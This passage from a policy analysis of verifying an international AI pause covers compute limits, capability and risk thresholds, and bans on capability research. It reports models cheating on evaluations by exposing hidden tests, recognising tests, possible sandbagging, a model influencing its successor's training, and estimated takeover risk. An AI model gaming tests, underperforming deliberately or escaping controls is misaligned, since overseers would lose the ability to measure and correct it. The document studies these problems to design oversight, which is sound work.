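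For a pause on superintelligence, finding any cluster that could reach the danger level matters most. The table assumes an illustrative danger level of 10^27 FLOP and the faster speed of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip. At 40% of that speed, a secret project would need about two and a half times as many chips. The last column is based on Scher and colleagues' judgements of how easy clusters of different sizes are to find.

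| Danger level (FLOP) | When reached, if the compute needed falls threefold a year | When reached, if it falls tenfold a year | H100s needed for a one-year run | Chance of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | At the start | At the start | 32,000 | Good |
| 10^26 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 3,200 | Uncertain |
| 10^25 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 320 | Doubtful |
| 10^24 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 32 | Poor |
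| 10^23 | 8.4 years | 4 years | 3 or 4 | Owners may legally keep this many unmonitored |
| 10^22 | 10.5 years | 5 years | Less than 1 | Ordinary computers begin to matter |

With threefold yearly progress, a secret project would need about 3,600 H100s at the end of year two. In the tenfold case, the discovery would immediately reduce that to about 360. Inspectors might have found the larger cluster but would probably miss the smaller one.

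The situation in the last row can come sooner because ordinary computers also get faster. Suppose a gaming computer has a fifth of an H100's speed, ignoring its smaller memory, which might make the training impractical. Running for a year, it could do about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. With threefold yearly algorithmic progress, the danger level would fall to that amount in about eleven years. If gaming computers at a given price also became 49% faster each year, as AI chips recently have, a year's run on a new one could reach the danger level in about eight years. With tenfold yearly algorithmic progress and the same hardware trend, it would take just over four years.

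Training spread over many small sites weakens the scheme further, because inspectors may not notice each one. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would restrict the size of models they can train. The draft by Scher and colleagues already sets such a cap at 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of sixteen H100s. If that proved insufficient, the parties could let people keep fewer chips without monitoring. Inspectors would then have many more owners to watch, and the rules would intrude further into ordinary work.

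Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to keep the most advanced AI under supervision while societies prepare their defences, and they don't expect it to prevent violations indefinitely. Scher and colleagues need verification to work for more than a few years, because the halt they propose might have to last for decades. They doubt that anyone could monitor all consumer computers if these became dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to try.

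## Limiting what AI systems can do: capability and risk thresholds

A compute limit weakens as better algorithms let developers build dangerous systems with less computation. A capability threshold, which limits what a model can do in tests, avoids this problem. If states ban any model that can carry out a long AI research project by itself, the ban applies whether the model took 10^26 or 10^22 FLOP to train.

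AI companies already use thresholds of this kind to choose safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates three models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High in self-improvement and "Critical", a more serious level, in cybersecurity. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards, according to system card passages that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A pause agreement would turn such a threshold into a ban, and someone other than the developer would have to decide whether a model had crossed it.

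The argument for a capability threshold has four premises:

- A model's danger depends on what it can do.
- Tests can measure what it can do.
- Testers can do this before the model is able to cause harm.
- Rival states will let each other run the tests.

### Whether danger follows from capability

A model's capabilities limit the harm it can do. A model that can't find flaws in software can't use them to break into a power station, however harmful its inclinations. For this reason, METR (2026) focused on capability when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, but expects a model's inclinations to matter more as capabilities grow.

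A model's actual risk may be well below the maximum its capabilities allow. Two equally capable models can differ in how often they deceive people and how closely their developers monitor them, but a capability threshold would ban both, even if one were safe. This error would make a pause stricter than necessary, but it wouldn't let a dangerous model through.

Deciding which capabilities to ban is harder. Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it can cause a catastrophe directly or substantially help to build another model that can. He also includes any model that somebody could modify to do either. This definition suits an agreement on superintelligence, because a model that automates AI research could come before the other dangerous models and quickly lead to them. But inspectors would then have to test what a model could do after further training, as well as what it can already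 do.

Nobody knows where to set a capability threshold. Barnett points out that it is hard to translate benchmark results into a level of risk, and that nobody can yet measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Algorithmic progress doesn't weaken a capability threshold, but negotiators could still set it too high from the start.

### How much the tests can tell

Testers normally measure a model's capabilities with a set of tasks. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. A treaty could ban any model with a horizon above 40 hours, about one working week.

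METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how difficult such a rule would be to apply. The model often cheated, for example by submitting code that revealed a task's hidden tests, and METR got three very different results depending on how it counted those attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
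| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The 40-hour rule would have allowed the model under the standard method and banned it under the other two. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, which is 4.6 doublings. METR's original data showed a doubling about every four months, so the gap between the estimates equals about a year and a half of progress. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

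Cheating doesn't always affect results this much. Anthropic lowered one of Claude Opus 4.6's scores from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more unintended solutions. METR's result was so sensitive because excluding the cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but according to the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One new task was to design tests for AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks resemble choosing a research direction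 more than coding exercises do, so they are better evidence of whether AI could take over research. But people have to grade them, and the United States and China would have to agree on the graders.

Tests may also exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter research tasks than the benchmarks suggest. METR accepts part of this criticism. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, in its study of Anthropic, warned that the index it used measures easily checked tasks and might overstate real improvement. If tests exaggerate, a treaty would ban some models too early, which is safer than missing a dangerous one.

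### Combining tests into an index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the capability scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues used to estimate algorithmic progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. (C and D stood for FLOP in the earlier formulas.) When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the scores, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

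ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, so their predicted scores differ only because of α. A model with a capability of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI, where α = 0.21, and 59% on WeirdML, where α = 0.08. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI measures capability more precisely but over a narrower range.

The calculation does not use training compute, so a small, efficient model gets the same number as a large one with the same scores, which is what a capability threshold needs.

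A benchmark score gives a less precise estimate of a model's capability where the curve is flatter. In a simplified version of the index, *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates that a score of 50% on one hard mathematics benchmark would place a model at 161.6 points, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4, because the curve is about five times flatter there. Suppose the treaty's limit is 170 points and inspectors want to be 95% sure that a model is below it. They could pass a model measured at up to 168.8 with the smaller error, but only up to 163.4 with the larger one.

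A pause would make capabilities easier to test. Test designers now have to keep up with improving models, but under a fixed limit they could match the difficulty of their tests to that limit, so that the tests are most precise near it.

A more serious weakness is that one number can hide uneven abilities. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those on launching them and 25% of those on writing code to serve models to users. A model could be excellent at AI research but mediocre at everything else, and its average would look harmless. A developer could even produce such a model to stay under the limit.

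*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* deals with part of this by giving each model four scores instead of one. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests an index that concentrates on risky abilities, above all AI research, and includes some private benchmarks, which are harder for companies to prepare for. Both ideas base each score on fewer tests, which makes it less certain. Epoch AI calls its work "just an early attempt in stitching AI benchmarks together".

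### Models that recognise tests

A test result is misleading if the model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues gave twelve models a mixture of 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

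These scores are probably an upper limit on what models notice in practice, because the researchers asked them directly. But models also raise the subject without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite work on OpenAI's o3, which started reasoning about the assessment during training that aimed only at capability. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi.

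Measures of evaluation awareness don't always agree. A review of the system card, *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that Anthropic saw the model mention tests more often while another of the company's measures moved in the opposite direction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

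Capability thresholds are vulnerable to sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. But the evidence that test awareness distorts results mostly concerns models' behaviour rather than their capabilities. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, and results on other tests changed little. This result doesn't show that the model had been hiding any skills.

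The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect sandbagging. They would briefly train the model on AI research tasks, which should bring out any hidden abilities, and use automated auditors to check whether the company had trained it to underperform. This seems reasonable if the auditors can read the company's records. A state that wanted to cheat could hide the records or submit a weaker model, so inspectors would also need proof that the model they test is the one in use.

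### A capability is known only after training

MIRI objects to capability limits because tests come after training. By the time anyone detects a violation, the developer may already have the forbidden model.

A government that deleted every copy of the model could not prove it to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of a model's weights "an unsolved problem". Training normally spreads many copies of the weights across different chips and saves intermediate versions. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if the training site kept tamper-proof logs, somebody might extract the weights by measuring the hardware's physical behaviour, and the developer has better access to the hardware than any outside thief.

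Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A state that kept one secret copy could therefore run it on a cluster too small for inspectors to find. Barnett proposes monitoring what the developer runs on its chips once such a model exists, and watching for stolen weights. Even that may be too late if somebody copied the weights before the monitoring began.

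There are three ways to get an earlier warning, and none is enough by itself.

Developers train small models and use scaling laws to predict the loss of a large one. Inspectors enforcing a capability threshold would have to translate that predicted loss into test scores, and the scores into real abilities. MIRI considers both translations difficult, but thinks forecasts might become reliable if a halt actually stopped progress in algorithms and data. A capability threshold is therefore easier to apply when the treaty also restricts research.

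**Tests during training.** Inspectors can test saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and stop the run if the scores get too close to the limit. MIRI's draft already lets the treaty's technical body ask for copies and order a halt. If inspectors test each time the total compute doubles, the model can't improve much between tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that better algorithms add about 6.5 points on the Epoch index for each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency. If extra compute has the same effect, a doubling adds about 6.5 × ln(2) = 4.5 points. However, a checkpoint has not been through post-training, so its score will understate what the finished model can do.

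**Small steps with a safety margin.** States could let each new model use at most twice the compute of the last one that passed, and refuse the next increase once the score came within a safety margin of the limit. The margin has to cover the next doubling, measurement error and improvements made after training. The doubling accounts for 4.5 points and measurement error for 1 to 7. Pistillo and colleagues cite post-training gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute, which would be roughly 10 to 22 points by the same conversion. The total margin would be between 16 and 33 points, compared with a gap of 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

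A margin that large would stop development far below the level the parties fear. They may accept that, since MIRI's compute limit also keeps new models behind the current frontier. But it would then be hard to defend the claim that a capability threshold permits everything harmless.

### Letting a rival run the tests

The best evidence on access comes from companies that cooperated with outside testers. Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with staff between August and October 2026. METR's full report was about 100 pages long, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".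 OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, though METR said it did not change its conclusions as a result.

Both companies had chosen to work with a nonprofit. Chinese officials testing an American model, or American officials testing a Chinese one, would be much less welcome. The AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to find it harder to agree on auditors than the US government would domestically.

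Inspectors could test the model without taking it away, though, by running agreed tests inside a trusted cluster and releasing only the scores. Baker and colleagues propose this kind of jointly guarded facility for checking training runs. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems could do some of the auditing, since the parties can shut them down and wipe their memory afterwards.

Another difficulty is deciding who sees the test questions in advance. If both governments do, either can train its models to do badly on them, but if only one does, the other has little reason to trust the result. Each side could write half the tests and reveal them only inside the cluster, and a model would fail if it crossed the limit on either half. Either state could then block the other's models by writing easy questions, so they would have to agree on the difficulty beforehand.

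Even good access doesn't prevent arguments about what a threshold means. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read the report as showing that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. If a threshold is defined by a phrase, rival governments can interpret the same evidence differently, and the developer has a strong interest in the more lenient interpretation.

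### Capping risk instead of capability

The AI Futures Project regards capability as an imperfect proxy for the risk of catastrophe, so its preferred long-term rule would cap that risk directly. A government would appoint several outside assessors and give them employee-level access to each AI company. Each assessor would estimate the risk from a company's planned activities over a set period, such as the next month. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require it to stay below the cap.

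The estimates would rest largely on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular use. A company might argue that a model is too weak to escape its controls, or that it is strong enough to try but the controls would catch it. The company would also need plans in case the model turns out more capable than expected, and evidence that managers would follow them.

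The AI Futures Project gives a worked example, with the warning that its numbers are highly uncertain. The example begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it beats top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed this takes 1.5 years and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. With the cap, assessors think they can reduce the total to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. If three companies share that risk evenly over 18 months, each month's risk r satisfies

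(1 − r)^(3 × 18) = 0.6

which gives r ≈ 0.9%, or roughly 1% per company per month. The AI Futures Project would allow less in the early months and more later, when the risk is harder to avoid. It admits that 1% is enormously high. The American aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour.

A monthly cap doesn't limit total risk, however, because risk accumulates for as long as the slowdown lasts. The table shows the total for three developers who run exactly at the cap every month, assuming the risks are independent.

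| Monthly cap for each developer | After 18 months | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 16% | 51% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 7% |

The 1% risk cap is for a short slowdown in one country that fears being overtaken. An international pause that might last for decades would need a cap of 0.01% or lower, and assessors have no record of past catastrophes that would let them tell a 0.01% risk from a 0.1% risk.

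If the risk estimates are good, a risk cap has advantages over a capability threshold. The cap would reward a company for lowering its risk with a safer training method, even one that is ten times less efficient. If a company caught a model trying to influence the training of its successor, it could withdraw that model and keep working on others. The cap would also restrict development most in the later stages, when the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable.

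The result depends heavily on who makes the estimates. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put a company's risk at 0.5%, 1% and 4%. The average is 1.8%, so the company exceeds a 1% cap. If the government removes the most worried assessor, the average falls to 0.75% and the company can continue. It would be difficult to prove that the government did this as a favour. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies will put pressure on assessors, and that a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it dislikes. It mentions METR's existing assessments as a forerunner, but those contain no numerical risk estimates.

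These problems get worse between rival states. American and Chinese assessors might each, in good faith, judge the other country's laboratories to be riskier than their own. Using the highest estimate instead of the average would protect each side from a lenient assessor on the other, but it would also let either side stop all development. That may be acceptable in a pause, because a deadlock leaves developers where they are. A risk estimate for a single month also tends to miss slower dangers, such as a competitor stealing the model.

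### Tests as the trigger for a compute limit

Capability tests are more useful for adjusting another limit than as the limit itself. The AI Futures Project would use them this way in the United States, to tighten or relax rules on how companies divide their computing capacity. In a treaty with a FLOP limit, the parties could agree on the highest score that a run at the limit may reach. If better methods raise the score of such a run by x points above that, the limit should fall by a factor of

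e^(x / 6.5)

to bring the score back down. A rise of 5 points would cut the limit by a factor of about 2.2.

Measurement error does less damage here. An error of 4 points, the larger figure in the example from *A benchmark is a sensor*, would make the new compute limit wrong by a factor of 1.85. That is small compared with the uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve, for which Ho's 80% interval is 2 to 50 times a year. The FLOP limit also remains in force while the parties repeat the tests, whereas under a pure capability threshold the same error lets a forbidden model exist.

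Tests can also show that research is speeding up. Ho and colleagues designed their scale partly for this, and METR used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the previous rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Without Anthropic's unreleased models, the estimate was about 1.7, so a treaty body that tested only public models would be late to detect a change of pace. Ho and colleagues' method looks for a single sudden break, and Epoch AI wants to get better at detecting gradual accelerations.

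A high score that inspectors have checked for cheating is good evidence that a method is dangerous, while a low score could result from sandbagging or from testers failing to bring out the model's full abilities. It would therefore be safer for a high score to lower the compute limit automatically, and for any increase to require both powers' agreement.

### A tenfold discovery under a capability threshold

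Suppose the treaty bans models above 150 points, GPT-5's level, and a developer has permission for a run that should reach 145. In year two, somebody publishes a method that makes training ten times more efficient. By the earlier conversion, the same run would now reach about 160. A compute limit would still allow the run, but the capability threshold would prohibit the finished model without anyone having to renegotiate the treaty.

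The developer would still have to find out in time. With the new method, the run would pass 150 points when slightly more than a fifth complete. Frequent tests on checkpoints could catch this, if an unfinished model scores about as well as a smaller finished one. If the developer tested only at the end, it would already have a model well over the limit and could no longer prove that it had deleted every copy.

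Under a risk cap, assessors could raise their risk estimates on the day the method was published for every company that planned to use it. They would first have to agree on how much the discovery mattered, probably from small experiments whose results might not hold at scale.

Neither rule helps with a project that inspectors don't know about, and the discovery would let such a project use a tenth as many chips. Inspectors would also need to test legal runs a tenth the previous size, and they would still need a FLOP count to identify those runs.

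## Prohibiting research that makes AI more capable

Compute limits and capability thresholds both leave people free to look for better methods, and each discovery lets a forbidden project be smaller and harder to detect. A research restriction would make that search illegal. Scher and colleagues include one in their draft agreement, although they think restricting research is normally a bad idea. The AI Futures Project's Plan A instead has developers publish their research.

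### The argument for a ban

Unless states restrict research that improves algorithms, algorithmic progress will make any compute limit ineffective before a decades-long pause ends. A ban on this research would slow progress enough for a limit to keep working, and the danger from AI justifies the ban despite its drawbacks.

Someone who wants only a short pause can reject this argument at the start, because with a danger level of 10^27 FLOP and threefold yearly progress, a limit of 10^24 FLOP lasts 6.3 years without any ban on research. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. That would be true only if the margin were much smaller or progress much faster, but nobody can rule out either. The case for restricting research is clearer if the halt must last decades. For the same limit to last 20 years, algorithmic progress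 can cut the compute needed by a factor of at most 1.4 a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 31% of the speed of threefold yearly progress and 15% of the speed of tenfold progress.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a compute cap alone would not pause AI development, even if set below the amounts developers commonly use, because data and algorithms would keep improving. The best objection is that the cap would itself slow research. The AI Futures Project estimates that stopping all growth in compute would eventually slow algorithmic progress to 30% of its normal speed. That is just slow enough for a 20-year pause if normal progress is threefold a year, but about twice as fast as such a pause would allow if it is tenfold. A limit on training runs alone would slow progress less. It would also give companies a stronger reason to look for efficient methods,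 since they could no longer improve their models by training bigger ones.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher expects a ban to reduce total effort on frontier research to about 1–10% of its former level, because most people and companies obey the law, investors would pull out, and the work would carry a stigma. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. The table shows how long the same compute limit would last at these reduced levels of effort. Two rows assume that the speed of progress follows the square root of effort, to allow for the possibility that researchers often duplicate each other's work, in which case losing 90% of them would slow progress by less than 90%.

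| Research effort that remains | Speed of algorithmic progress | Lifetime if the yearly reduction was 3 | Lifetime if it was 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | Unchanged | 6.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 10%, square root | 32% | 20 years | 9.5 years |
| 10%, proportional | 10% | 63 years | 30 years |
| 1%, square root | 10% | 63 years | 30 years |
| 1%, proportional | 1% | Over 600 years | 300 years |

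The people who carry on may be the ones who matter most. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI at tens of thousands, though the count ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is included. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but that probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. If 1–10% of 20,000 researchers carried on, that would be 200 to 2,000 people, and a government could include the whole critical group among them.

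Barnett replies that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers without anyone noticing, because there are so few of them. This is plausible while research depends on famous people. A ban therefore looks likely to work against companies and universities, but much less certain to work against a determined state.

Prohibiting this research would mean giving up better products and losing a good deal of investment. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) compares AI with the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned. Their market was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion. A yearly market and a company's market value aren't directly comparable, but opposition to an AI ban would clearly be much stronger than opposition to the Montreal Protocol was.

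A ban might also hold back the safety research that a pause is supposed to make time for. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that work on capabilities is almost inseparable from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, philosophical arguments and a few toy experiments, with results the essay describes as poor.

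A pause now would leave researchers better placed than one at the time of GPT-3, because they could keep studying existing models, which are far more capable. Some questions, such as what it means for a system to have values, may need better concepts more than better models. But some safety problems may appear only in systems more capable than today's. Scher and colleagues also expect this, but they conclude that nobody should build such a system to study it, because people might not survive its first failure. Whether it is acceptable to give up the safety research that a ban would prevent depends largely on whether people would survive such a failure.

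### What MIRI's draft restricts

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. It lists four kinds:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities or dramatically cut the compute needed
- methods for training a model across many scattered sites, or for getting around the compute limits
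- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The treaty's technical body would have a Research Controls division, with a representative from each party, to sort this research into two classes. Controlled research may continue, but states must monitor it and let the division review it. States must prevent prohibited research altogether, and may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or supply chips for it. The list is long because a company might split a project between countries, for example by hiring someone in one country to operate chips in another.

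The draft leaves the division to decide which research belongs in which class. The division also answers researchers' questions about the boundary and can move it. As with the compute limit, emergency changes expire after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them. If the existing rules didn't cover a promising new kind of AI, either the United States or China could therefore keep research on it legal.

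Research on particular applications stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities. The draft encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

Under Article IX, a domestic agency in each country keeps in touch with researchers whose work is close to what is banned, punishes violations, and runs a secure channel for people who make a forbidden discovery by accident. Each country sets its own penalties, which must be proportionate but strong enough to deter. MIRI's commentary cites the prison terms in America's nuclear secrecy law and suggests that states might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

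### Where the boundary is hard to draw

Efficiency research is the largest problem, because the draft doesn't define "significantly" or "dramatically". If 48 papers each cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.05, none of them would look dramatic, but together they would cut it more than tenfold. The division would have to judge a field's combined progress and restrict the next small step because of the ones before it.

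The draft is also unclear about research on running models. MIRI's commentary says the ban must cover algorithms for inference, but the article mentions only training. A method that halves the compute needed for inference saves electricity for every user, but it also lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers.

Research on chips is easier to identify but hard to ban without wider damage. MIRI wants to stop it because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. But according to the draft's notes, there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, which are made with some of the same processes. A ban on manufacturing research could therefore hold back phones and ordinary computers. If the ban covered only designs specialised for AI, general advances in manufacturing would still make AI chips faster.

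Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a network produces its answers, doesn't appear in Article VIII. The case for allowing it is strong, because it could help governments judge when it is safe to end the pause. But researchers who discover why a model fails at long calculations may also learn how to fix it. Treating this work as controlled research would make sense, because people could still do it and the division could check the results before publication.

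Some safety methods directly make models more capable. The standard example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers used this method to make models follow instructions and avoid harm, and it also made them much more useful. Article VIII would probably restrict a new method of this kind, whatever its purpose. The draft lets the technical body exempt safety evaluations from the training limits, but evaluations are only part of safety research.

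The draft gives scientific discovery as an example of a permitted application, but a model that can plan chemistry experiments may also be able to plan AI experiments. Scher suggests a rule that could help by limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors could check both, although nobody can yet prove an upper limit on what a model can do.

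### How inspectors could find banned research

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A state may run a secret project with good security and hidden data centres. A known company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, has the skills for banned research but generally obeys the law. Rogue academics and others with few resources may break the rules out of conviction, but would probably make slow progress unless they found a new paradigm.

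He lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Five of them prevent violations rather than detect them, but would still give other countries more confidence.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Code review by AI, resident auditors, review before publication, tests for unexplained capability gains |
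| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, monitoring what users ask models to do |
| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development and spread of AI that can do AI research, keeping today's methods and data secret |

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to detect secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Under the same rule, someone who exposed a company's secret project would receive $10–30 million of a $100 million fine. Nobody is likely to collect a fine from a state, so the parties would need to set aside money in advance to reward people who expose state projects. MIRI also warns in its commentary that such rewards could look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

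The draft lets American and Chinese officials interview researchers who have done restricted work or now work close to it, and track where they are employed. The interviews would help find people who had disappeared from ordinary jobs. A researcher's home state may send someone to the interview to prevent misconduct, but that person's presence could also frighten the researcher into silence.

Scher suggests funding research into lie detection, though scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Even a fairly good test would flag mostly innocent people if very few of those tested were lying. Suppose interviewers question 20,000 researchers, 20 of whom are hiding their work on a secret project. A test that catches 80% of liars and wrongly accuses 10% of honest people would flag 16 members of the project and about 2,000 innocent researchers. The results might help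 interviewers decide whom to investigate, but they could not prove that any particular researcher had lied.

Resident auditors are better suited to known companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. At an AI company that had switched to running existing models, auditors could talk to staff, read records and check that the old research teams had stopped, though they could not read all the code a large company writes.

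Scher therefore ranks code review by AI above human auditors. An AI system would scan the company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only what inspectors need to know, for example that a program contains a new training algorithm. This would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would have to make sure that the company had submitted everything and that nobody had tricked the system. The system would also need to understand AI research well, which is one of the abilities the treaty is meant to contain.

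Inspectors could also look for the effects of banned research. If compute and methods stay fixed, models should stop improving, so a model that scores much higher than expected suggests somebody has broken the rules. By the conversion in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a tenfold gain in efficiency should add about 15 points on the Epoch index. That is well above the measurement error of 1 to 7 points. A 20% gain would add only about one point, which inspectors could easily miss. They would also need access to the model, so the method can't reveal a project that keeps its models secret. Scher treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate, since researchers are still poor at predicting capabilities and models increasingly recognise tests.

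Some mechanisms require few resources. Five or more employees from different divisions could sign regular statements that the company is doing no banned research, much as American executives have to certify financial reports. Companies could also register research plans in advance, which would prevent accidental violations and make it harder to claim ignorance later. Neither measure would stop a competent state that had decided to cheat.

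Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective against secret projects, and automated checks to work best at known companies. He is uncertain how easy verification would be. In the 2025 talk, he called verification one of the plan's weak points and described his list of methods as "a kitchen sink approach".

### Small experiments and automated researchers

Many experiments are too small to detect. Around half of the methods in Barnett's count took less than about 10^21 FLOP to develop. At the speed MIRI assumes, the sixteen H100s that anyone may keep unmonitored could perform that much computation in about 18 hours. From outside, a banned experiment on such a cluster looks the same as a legal one. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

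On monitored chips, software could look for suspicious patterns in power use and memory traffic, much as cloud companies detect secret cryptocurrency mining. But mining repeats a distinctive calculation, while a test of a new training method may look like ordinary training, so inspectors would usually have to see the code to tell the difference.

Researchers doing banned work are easier to catch when they try an idea at scale. A secret group with a few hidden chips would want to use a large monitored data centre for its final training run, but inspectors there compare the code with a list of approved methods. If this check works, the group also needs a large hidden data centre. A state that already has one avoids the check.

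AI systems that can do research would make a ban easier to enforce in some ways and harder in others. They are easy to copy, and small ones may run on consumer hardware. They don't need salaries, the threat of prison doesn't deter them, and inspectors can't rely on them to report a crime. Scher's estimate that effort would fall to 1–10% of its former level depends on deterring people, so it is a poor guide to a project in which AI does most of the work. Such a project would need chips and a capable model but hardly any researchers. Barnett considers restrictions aimed at human researchers far less effective in that situation.

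Inspectors could monitor AI systems much more closely than they could monitor people. Recording everything a model does raises fewer legal and moral objections than recording everything a scientist does. A data centre could scan each request and answer for signs of AI research, or run only models from an approved list. AI companies already scan for prohibited uses, such as seeking help with biological weapons.

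Users could evade scanning by disguising research as something else, and companies would have to prove to foreign inspectors that they had scanned everything. An approved list of models would need chips that can prove which model they are running. The closest precedent is copy protection for films and software, which has a poor record. Both methods also depend on finding nearly all the relevant chips, because running a model takes so few.

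Companies already use AI for much of their programming, so the task for a treaty signed in a few years might be very different from the one MIRI had in mind in 2025. The earlier governments stop the training of AI systems that are better at research, the longer checks on people will remain useful.

### What earlier research controls show

*Restricting Dangerous Research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reviews controls on nuclear, cryptographic, chemical and biological research as possible models for restricting AI research. These controls differ in whether governments restricted knowledge, weapons or money.

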